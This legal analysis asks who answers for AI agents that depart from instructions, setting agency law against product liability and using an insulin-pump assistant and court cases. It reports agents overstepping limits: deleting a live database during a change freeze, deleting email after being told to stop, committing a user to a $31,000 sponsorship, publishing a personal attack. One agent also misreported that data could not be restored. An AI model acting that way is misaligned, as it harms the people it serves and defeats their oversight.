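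Geistfeld tentatively suggests that courts hold some AI agents to the care of a reasonable person, an approach that relies more on comparing AI agents to people. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that people and AI agents increasingly share online environments and need to coordinate, which is easier if both meet the same standard. Where a model's inner workings matter, he expects that courts will need targeted strict liability rules to overcome the difficulty of proof. His project for the American Law Institute will not cover user liability until a second round, so it will not soon settle when a user must pay for harm an assistant causes to someone else.

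A standard of care does not settle whether an assistant may disobey. If a patient orders 10 units of insulin and a nurse gives 4, the nurse may have carefully read the glucose chart and chosen a medically sensible dose, but has still disobeyed the patient.

### Loyalty and lawfulness as design rules

Desai and Riedl would use agency law mainly as a specification for engineers. They think developers who train models to be helpful, harmless and honest should also train them to be loyal. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and it pays $350 although another shop sells the identical model for $300. It might have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop opposes animal cruelty, which matches the values in its training, or because the agent's developer earns a commission there. Either way, the AI agent was helpful and stayed within the user's budget,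 but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

Desai and Riedl also conclude that an AI agent could legally be the deployer's agent if it is built to rank the deployer's instructions above the user's, as OpenAI's Model Spec does. On that view, if the pump company told its assistant to reduce risky doses, the assistant obeyed its principal when it delivered 4 units. The user is then a customer whose order the company's representative declined to fill, and section 8.09 does not help him. He might reply that the assistant appears to work for him because it takes his orders all day.

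Software has an advantage over human agents in that a developer can build in a requirement to report to the user, and the program has little room to depart from it. Desai and Riedl recommend that an AI agent explain a planned action before taking it, so that the user can correct any misunderstanding. They do not want every action to need approval, since that would annoy users and defeat the purpose of delegating. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask permission before significant actions, but a *Washington Post* reporter found that it had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without consulting him.

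A specification does not determine who pays when a company ignores it. A plaintiff could use loyalty or advance explanation as evidence of a reasonable alternative design, but the claim would still be one of product liability. Desai and Riedl would probably accept that result, because they warn that the more independence courts attribute to software, the more its makers will try to disclaim responsibility for it.

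*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse actions that would be illegal if a person took them. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. The proposal fits section 8.09, which requires obedience only to lawful instructions. It would also prevent a principal from using software to carry out a crime that a human employee might have refused to commit.

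The law gives less guidance on most departures meant to protect the user, because people may lawfully do many things that are bad for them. An adult who orders too much insulin for himself commits no crime, so a system that only follows the law has no reason to reduce the dose. If the system has information that he is about to drive, obeying him might contribute to a tort against someone else. It would then have to predict both his blood sugar and a court's view of reasonable care, and the court's view may be harder to predict.

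### Yao's use of the interaction log

Each of these approaches assigns an AI system one role, or one role at a time. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes letting the role change from step to step. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when they share a goal, their plans mesh, they respond to each other and they all know this. Yao thinks AI systems only behave as if they share intentions with their users, but this behavior leads users to supervise them less. Harm often occurs where the apparent cooperation breaks down.

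The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- *Pure tool use.* The user controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product law applies.
- *Joint planning.* The user sets a goal and the system chooses the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. Or the system gives advice and the user carries it out, as a lawyer might rely on an accountant.
- *Autonomous drift.* The system changes its goal or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. This corresponds to a frolic.

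To classify the step that caused the harm, a court would put four questions to the log, meaning the timestamped record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and approvals:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible, legally consequential or harmful to a third party?

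An unauthorised step still counts as joint planning if the log links it to the user's goal. It counts as drift only if that link is missing, or if the system pursued a new final aim that it never presented to the user. High risk creates a duty to ask for confirmation but does not affect whether the step counts as joint planning or drift.

On this test, silently reducing the insulin dose is probably joint planning. The user wanted insulin to control his blood sugar, and the assistant chose a smaller amount for the same purpose. It erred by making a risky change without confirmation. Rationing insulin until the next delivery looks more like drift, because the user never mentioned supplies. But having insulin tomorrow also helps control diabetes, so a court could connect rationing to the user's goal by describing that goal broadly enough.

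Classifying each step separately is useful when an assistant works for a long time. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and did not review the post. Yao treats the original delegation as joint planning and writing the attack as a shift towards drift. Publishing it raises the question of confirmation again. The operator's share of the blame would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

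### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least arrange meetings there. According to a *New York Times* report of March 2026 that Yao analyses, he gave the job to an AI agent and went to sleep. The agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

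Yao classifies this as joint planning, although it might seem an obvious frolic. Heyneman had not authorised the sponsorship, but it was a means to his goal of getting to Davos. On the contractor analogy, he would not be responsible for a method that he neither controlled nor knowingly approved. The developer, the deployer or the supplier of the agent's tools might be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he would share the fault.

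The result is sensible, but the contractor rule is an odd way to reach it. That rule concerns who pays when a contractor injures someone, whereas the organisers wanted Heyneman to honour a deal. If the agent were human, the rules on authority would be the relevant ones. A reasonable assistant would not infer from a request for meetings that Heyneman wished to spend $31,000, so the agent lacked actual authority. The organisers could rely only on *apparent authority*, which binds a principal whose own words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

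Two cases that DeMott discusses show how far apparent authority reaches. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The court held that the address alone did not make Recovery Express liable, since otherwise even a night watchman with company email could bind the company. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), an agent hired singers for recitals and promised them unconditional payment, contrary to his secret instructions. The company had to pay because it had put him in a position where such terms were normal.

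A human assistant writing from Heyneman's email account would be closer to the man with the railcars, so Heyneman would have a good case for refusing to pay. Treating the AI agent as only a tool could be worse for him, because the message accepting the sponsorship would then arguably be his own, as if he had sent a fax by mistake. Statutes on automated contracts mostly start from this view. Users may therefore prefer to call an assistant a disobedient agent when it has spent their money, even if they would call it a defective tool after an injury.

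Yao generalises from such incidents to a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. A system would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty and sources when giving advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode would bear more of the fault if something went wrong, but would not be authorising everything the system does. Permission to send replies, for example, would not cover defamatory ones.

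### From a frolic to strict liability

Yao reasons that when an assistant departs from the user's instructions, the user's liability ends, as an employer's does when an employee goes on a frolic, and that liability "collapses into strict product liability" for the developer. The developer's liability does not follow from the end of the user's. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employer is not liable, but the victim can still sue the employee. The doctrine has never made the people who trained the employee liable in his place. With software, there is nobody in the employee's position to sue, so the victim needs an independent reason to hold the developer liable.

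Yao relies on design defect law, arguing that a system is defective if it can drift and has no mandatory check on its goals. In states that follow the Restatement (Third) of products liability, however, the plaintiff must prove that such a check was a reasonable alternative design. Yao concedes that these checks are "costly and imperfect" and that users may become used to confirmation screens. Under this reasonableness test, which is much less strict than the rule for an exploding soda bottle, a developer that had installed reasonable checks might win even though its system drifted.

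DeMott would reject the comparison with a frolic. She writes that a malfunctioning electronic agent "is not analogous to an employee" on one. Under her view, the user can still avoid liability for some accidents. A careful driver whose brakes fail without warning is not ordinarily liable for the crash, and the person he hits can sue the carmaker. A court could treat the user of an assistant that departs from instructions the same way, leaving the victim to sue the developer, without deciding whether the assistant was on a frolic.

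The comparison to a frolic fits protective departures particularly badly, because an employee on a frolic is not trying to serve the employer. An assistant that cuts a dose to keep its user conscious is serving him, even if it is mistaken. A human employee who did the same would normally remain within the scope of employment, and the employer would have to compensate any stranger hurt as a result.

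Drift may also be harder to prove than the four questions suggest. A log can show that an assistant sent a command, but it is weaker evidence of the goal behind the command. Desai and Riedl caution that the reasoning a model writes out may not match how it produced its output. The party that keeps the log also often has the most to lose from it. Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences from missing or selective records. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, but it would not reveal a goal that the system never recorded.

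### The dosing example under both bodies of law

The question in agency law is whether the user authorised what the assistant did, while in product law it is whether the company chose a reasonably safe design. The table treats the user as the assistant's principal and assumes that he is awake and the assistant does not mention its prediction.

| | Agency law | Product law |
|---|---|---|
| **Obey: deliver 10 units** | Authorised, because the order was clear and lawful. A human agent who foresaw the danger would still have breached the duty to mention it. | Defective if asking first, or overriding, was a reasonable alternative that would have prevented more harm. |
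| **Depart: deliver 4 units** | Unauthorised, even if the prediction was right, unless the user had agreed to overrides in advance. | Not defective if the override was safer than any reasonable alternative. Defective if asking first was safer. |

Asking the user before departing from an instruction often satisfies both product defect law and agency law. In the earlier example, asking was also the least harmful policy at most error rates, but silent overriding did less harm when nearly all the flagged orders were mistaken. In that situation, a company can build the safer product only if its assistant disobeys users. The company could avoid this conflict by explaining the override and getting the user's agreement when he sets up the pump, because he would then have authorised the later departure.

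## How courts have chosen between tool and agent

Judges have mostly chosen between treating a program as a tool and treating it as an agent in cases without physical injury, such as disputes over online shopping, job applications, an airline fare and cryptocurrency trades. In each case, a program carried out the task, and the court had to decide which person or company the law should treat as having acted or known something.

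### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can carry out tasks for the user, such as finding and buying a product on Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and chose not to send Amazon a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

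In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted her order.

The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the appeals court, reasoned that "whoever" means a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A person or an organisation must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers.

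That alone did not help Perplexity, because both the user and Perplexity were directing the tool. The court chose between them by looking at how the system was built. The browser runs on the user's own machine, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step on the page. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The clearest account of this design came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, so it was the user who had accessed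 them, with the Assistant's help.

The legal result could have been different if Perplexity had run the browser in its own data centre and logged in with the user's password. The user would have typed the same request and received the same parcel, but Perplexity's computers would have been contacting Amazon's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. The law firm WSGR advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their tools visit. That is sensible advice about a hacking statute, but the location of the browser has little bearing on who should pay if the Assistant does something harmful.

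Perplexity told the court that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, and suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That analogy would have made Perplexity the actor. The court did not adopt any of these comparisons.

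The court had another reason to read the act narrowly. The act creates crimes as well as civil claims, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted people prosecuted for using a shopping assistant.

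The court limited its decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also declined to address whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. *Amazon* therefore offers little help to an AI company defending itself against an injured user. Calling its AI a "tool" may even hurt the company, since people injured by defective tools have been suing the makers for a century.

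The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's bid for a rehearing on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If those servers did communicate directly with Amazon's, the August decision will lose its factual basis.

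### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was not the employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains, so the question was whether Workday was an agent of the companies that used its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had alleged enough to show that it was, because employers had allegedly delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She accepted that spreadsheets and email programs are not agents, because nobody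 has delegated responsibility to them, but wrote that "Workday does qualify" (quoted by the law firm Seyfarth). She also wrote that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green).

The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, the company, not its screening software, though her comparison with spreadsheets can suggest otherwise. The software's functions are evidence of how much of the employers' work Workday took on. If Workday can prove that its tools mechanically apply criteria that each employer has set, the tools will look more like spreadsheets, which will make Workday look less like an agent.

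Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group of applicants, even though they had applied for different jobs at different companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants sue over *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group. Lin disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Two weeks earlier, she had allowed the plaintiffs' California claims to continue.

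In a procedural ruling on 1 June, the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs could not have it. In a product case, an injured pump user would want the pump company's figures on mistaken overrides, and the company may try to withhold them on the same ground if it tested through its lawyers.

### The chatbot, the trading program and the car

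Air Canada argued that a chatbot on its website should be treated as a separate actor. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt applied for the discount after he flew, and the airline refused.

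In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation over information from the airline's chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, heard the case. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

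The airline would have done no better if the chatbot had been a person. A company generally answers for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada needed the chatbot to be independent enough to take the blame and yet not an employee, a position that no human customer service worker occupies. (California's AB 316 now rules out a related defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.)

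*Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned knowledge. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. Short of data, B2C2's program fell back on a fail-safe price its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform accepted that price while automatically closing out the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

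Quoine's defence was mistake. A contract can be void if one side was fundamentally mistaken about a term and the other side knew it, but no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The majority held that the court should look at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had not foreseen that anyone would trade at the fail-safe price by mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that a reasonable trader who learned of such prices would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

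The majority's rule depends on the programs being deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. The trial judge had compared them to a kitchen blender, and left open what should happen when a program could be said to have a mind of its own. The rule would be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody at a pump company types in a particular dose, such as 4 units at lunch on Tuesday, the way B2C2's programmer typed in the number 10. A court could still ask what the company knew about the circumstances in which its assistant cuts doses, but that question is about a policy rather than a transaction.

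Oscar Nilsson came closest to asking a court to judge a machine as it would a person. In December 2017, a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco began to change lanes, then returned to its lane and collided with his motorcycle. His complaint in *Nilsson v. General Motors* made a single claim of negligence, on the theory that the car itself had driven carelessly. Most plaintiffs would have alleged a defect in the car. Nilsson's theory resembles the standard that Geistfeld has since suggested for AI agents that replace human labour, and it might have spared him from having to propose a better design. The defendant was still GM, which settled with Nilsson in 2018, so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently.

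In 2026 a German court reached a result much like *Moffatt*, ruling that Google is responsible for its AI search summaries. Unlike a list of links to other people's writing, a summary is written by Google's own system, and if a mistake appears only in the summary, there is no other author to sue.

### Whether the statute decides the framing

*Amazon* and *Mobley* suggest that courts choose the framing that suits the statute they are applying. In *Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit was applying a criminal law against "whoever" accesses a computer, so it looked for one person and resolved doubts against liability. Lin read "agent" broadly in *Mobley* because the civil rights law expressly covers agents, and her reading kept employers from avoiding that law by handing hiring decisions to a supplier.

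The technology alone did not determine either result. Perplexity's users delegated their shopping much as Workday's customers delegated their screening, so a judge who took Lin's approach could have called Perplexity the shopper's agent. Tung's remark about the key makes much the same point. A judge who took the Ninth Circuit's approach could have said that the employers rejected Mobley using Workday's tool.

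But the statute can't be the whole explanation, because *Moffatt* and *Quoine* involved no such statute. The claims in those cases rested on misrepresentation and mistake, which are judge-made doctrines, and the judges still attributed what the software did to a person or company. They seem to have started from the fact the claim required, such as a statement or a state of mind, and then looked for the person or company that could best supply it. *Garcia* fits this pattern too, since the claim required a product and the judge treated a chatbot app as one.

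The word "agent" did not mean in any of these cases that the software owed a duty to anyone. Workday is an agent because it is a company that took on its customers' work. Air Canada tried to separate itself from its chatbot and failed, and Nilsson sued GM rather than its software.

The tool framing has helped companies avoid legal consequences, up to a point. Perplexity used it to defeat Amazon's injunction, although contract and tort claims remain possible. B2C2 kept an extraordinary bargain because only the programmer's state of mind counted, and the programmer had not thought about the problem. The agent framing has not yet helped a company avoid legal consequences in these cases, and in *Mobley* it brought a supplier under a statute that might not otherwise have applied to it.

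Treating an AI agent as a tool may disadvantage its users. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's success leaves its customers, since they are now the people who accessed Amazon. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with them. Constantin reports that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed its users a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions to which "our customers have agreed".

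Under both *Amazon* and *Mobley*, the more a system decides for itself, the stronger the argument for treating the company that supplies it as the legally relevant actor. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the Assistant could not work without the user's direction, and allowed that a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a website. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from programs to which nobody delegates decisions. How much autonomy is enough is unsettled, and Goldman describes the point at which a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor as an "undefined and currently invisible line".

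### If the Assistant had ignored its user

No court appears to have decided a case in which an AI agent acted against its user's instructions and the user sued the company behind it. *Moffatt* comes nearest, but there the airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy, not the customer's instructions, and the airline had to compensate the customer.

The reasoning in *Amazon* would be harder to apply if the Assistant disobeyed. Suppose a user asks it to compare kettles and tells it not to open his account. It opens the account anyway, looks through his past orders and buys a kettle.

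The act requires intentional access, and this user did not intend anyone to enter that part of the site. According to WSGR, Perplexity argued on appeal that any intent belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. Perplexity could not make that argument here. But the Assistant would still be a tool, and Perplexity's servers would still never have contacted Amazon's, so a court that followed each step of the August decision might conclude that nobody had intentionally accessed the account.

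A court might accept that gap in a criminal statute. Or it might rely on what the Ninth Circuit left open, and reason that a company exercises its own control when its servers issue an instruction the user has forbidden. The second answer seems better, because the user's direction was the main reason for calling him the actor. But Amazon would still have to prove that Perplexity intended the access, and developers do not ordinarily intend their models' mistakes.

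Not every departure from instructions would raise this problem. If the user sends the Assistant into his account to buy a kettle and it buys a toaster, he has still chosen to enter the account, so the answer on access is the same. When the Ninth Circuit considered whether Amazon would suffer harm without an injunction, it thought that users would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience because they had chosen to use it, according to SCC Online. The court therefore treated the user as the one who enters the store, but expected him to blame the Assistant for what it does there.

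The missing intent matters much less to an injured person, because neither negligence nor strict liability requires it. The pump user ordered 10 units and received 4, so the company has no good basis in *Amazon* for arguing that he used the pump as a tool to deliver the 4 units himself. Many product claims begin with a tool that fails to do what its user set it to do.

A departure meant to protect the user would also be easier to attribute to the company than an error. If Perplexity had trained the Assistant to check past orders before every purchase, whatever the user said, to stop people buying things they already owned, Perplexity would have intended those entries into the account. A pump company that builds its assistant to cut risky doses has likewise decided in advance that the assistant won't follow some instructions, even though the company knows nothing about the particular user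 or what he ate for lunch.

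## Causation, defences and the kinds of loss that can be recovered

A plaintiff who has shown a defect can still lose. He must also prove that the defect caused his injury, and the company may argue that he was partly to blame. Tort law also leaves some kinds of loss uncompensated, including many of the losses that AI agents cause.

### What would have happened if the assistant had obeyed

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defect. If the user complains that the insulin assistant should have obeyed him, the court compares what happened with the 4 units he received to what would have happened with the 10 he ordered. If he was about to eat a large meal, 10 units would have kept his blood sugar normal, so the assistant's departure from his instruction put him in hospital.

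The comparison is harder if obeying the instruction would have hurt him too. Suppose he needed 7 units of insulin. The 4 units he received left his blood sugar too high and put him in hospital, which cost him $20,000. The 10 units he asked for would have made it too low, and he would have fainted and broken his wrist, at a cost of $15,000. The departure then caused the hospital stay but also prevented the broken wrist.

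New Hampshire's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932). A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's live wire and was electrocuted. The court reasoned that the damages depended on what the fall would have done to him. If it would have killed him anyway, the electrocution had caused very little loss. On that reasoning, the pump user would recover about $5,000, or nothing if fainting would have cost him more than $20,000.

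The test for causation must match the defect the plaintiff alleges, so what would have happened had the assistant obeyed is the right comparison only when the alleged defect is disobedience. A user who claims that the assistant should have asked before acting must show how he would have answered. A pedestrian who makes the same claim after the pump delivered all 10 units must show that the question would have stopped the user. In the earlier example, users confirmed only a tenth of their mistaken orders, which would help the pedestrian's case considerably.

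### Proof by probabilities

Nobody can repeat the afternoon with a larger dose, so the plaintiff has to argue from probabilities. He must show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Let *a* be the share of similar users who end up in hospital with high blood sugar after 4 units, and *b* the share who do so after 10. If the smaller dose never prevents this particular injury, the probability that it caused a given user's injury is

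(*a* − *b*) / *a*,

which is more than one half only if the smaller dose more than doubles the risk.

Suppose 30 in every 100 such users end up in hospital after 4 units. If 10 of the 100 would have been hospitalised after 10 units, the probability that the lower dose caused an injured user's hospitalisation is 20/30, or about 67%, and the user has a good case. If 18 would have been hospitalised, the probability is 12/30, or 40%, and the user needs evidence about his own circumstances, such as a receipt for a large lunch. Without such evidence, the company would pay none of the 30 users, although its assistant injured 12 of them.

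Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where it is also uncertain what a different treatment would have achieved. Some states let malpractice plaintiffs recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. If that rule applied to the pump, a user who lost a 40% chance of avoiding a $20,000 injury would receive $8,000. But most courts that accept the rule have confined it to medical negligence, so a product plaintiff would be asking a court to extend it.

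### What logs can and cannot show

A good log settles whether a departure occurred, because it can show the order, the dose, the glucose readings and the prediction. But it does not record what the user would have eaten, or which button he would have pressed on a screen that the pump never showed him.

A record sometimes also shows where an instruction was lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected a personal agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to get her approval before acting. It started deleting her messages without approval and continued after she told it to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that the agent had lost the instruction during "context compaction", in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue. She could not stop it from her phone and, in a post that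 Willison (2026) reproduces, described running to her computer. If the log confirms her account, storing standing instructions where compaction cannot remove them may be a reasonable alternative design.

An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had violated his instructions and had panicked. It also replied that he could not restore the data, but he then did so himself. A jury should trust the agent's explanation that it panicked no more than its incorrect statement about restoring the data.

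Plaintiffs may not need to explain why the system acted as it did. Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that a court could infer fault from the fact alone that a self-driving car ran a red light. A log showing 10 units ordered and 4 delivered is less conclusive, because the assistant may have had a good reason to deliver fewer.

### Misuse, shared fault and altered systems

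A company is generally not liable for a use of its product that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Few misuses of an assistant are that hard to foresee. The pump's maker can expect typing errors, and it can probably expect a user who dislikes overrides to enter a false glucose reading to get round them. A ban in the terms of service does not make a use unforeseeable and, if anything, suggests that the company had thought of it.

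Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the award. In California a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, even in a strict liability case, so a user who is 25% at fault for a $20,000 injury receives $15,000. Some other states give nothing to a plaintiff who is more than half at fault.

If the user's order was correct and the assistant ignored it, the company has to find fault in what the user did afterwards. For example, the user may have seen "Delivered 4 of 10 units" on the screen and carried on eating. The company can't make this argument if the assistant departed from the order without telling the user.

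Assumption of risk is a stronger defence but harder to establish. Under the commentary to section 402A, a user who discovers a defect and unreasonably goes on using the product cannot recover, but a user who carelessly fails to notice the defect can. Someone who switches on an autonomous mode knows that the system will act without asking him and will sometimes choose badly, so Yao would have him bear more of the fault. But he has not agreed that the system may ignore a limit he set when he switched it on. Yue had told her agent to confirm first, which is close to the opposite of accepting unsupervised deletions. A company could reply that a person who works on alignment knows better than almost anyone that agents lose track of instructions.

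A developer may also blame the deployer for changing the system. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for the design of a plastic moulding machine after the plaintiff's employer cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. A pump company that disabled the developer's confirmation step would be in much the same position as that employer. But developers sell general-purpose models for deployers to configure. If the developer offered "confirm dose changes" as a setting, turning it off was a normal use of the model, and the developer would have to argue that leaving the choice to deployers was reasonable.

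### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars this defence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, and gave Air Canada's attempt as its example. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude all evidence of an AI system's behaviour. The Senate amended the bill that September to clarify the point, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation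 or foreseeability", and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The pump company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the assistant chose 4 units on its own. It can still argue that 10 units would have hurt the user as badly, that he ignored a message, or that a deployer changed the settings. Since an assistant is neither a person nor an entity, a jury presumably cannot assign it part of the fault.

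The word "used" covers customers as well as companies. If the pump user hits a pedestrian, he cannot argue in his defence that the AI did it, but he can still argue that he was careful and had no reason to expect the dose he got.

Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. Defendants can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which resembles the argument AB 316 bars. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the *Journal of Tort Law*, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the path to it was novel or obscure, and argues that accepting this would misplace responsibility. Tort law generally requires the kind of harm, such as a wrong dose, to be foreseeable, but not each step towards it.

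### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work on a test version of the system, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to contain the real data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway, which hosted the data, did not ask for confirmation. Railway also stored the backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too.

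Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. The wording of the rule it quoted afterwards concerned commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. Cursor could argue that the rule did not cover deleting a hosted volume, but nobody who understood the rule's purpose would have read it that way.

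PocketOS may bear some of the fault. The agent used an access key that the company had left in an unrelated file. Crane says he did not know the key could delete data and would never have stored it there if he had known.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that PocketOS got its data back two days later. Tort law may not provide compensation for this failure, even though it was serious, because nobody was hurt and no equipment broke.

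### The economic loss rule

*Pure economic loss* is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to other property. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff usually cannot recover it through negligence or product liability. One justification is that buyers and sellers can decide in their contract who bears such losses. Another is that a single failure can cost very many people money, and liability to all of them would have no obvious limit.

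The defective product does not count as "other property". In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused tort damages for ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in a 2025 case against Apple that the rule in Illinois also bars tort damages for repair costs, replacement costs and lost profits.

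An unwanted purchase is therefore economic loss in every state, whether an agent buys a dozen eggs or a Davos sponsorship. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) points out that the safeguard failure behind a small unauthorised purchase might have allowed a much bigger one, but the bigger loss would still be economic.

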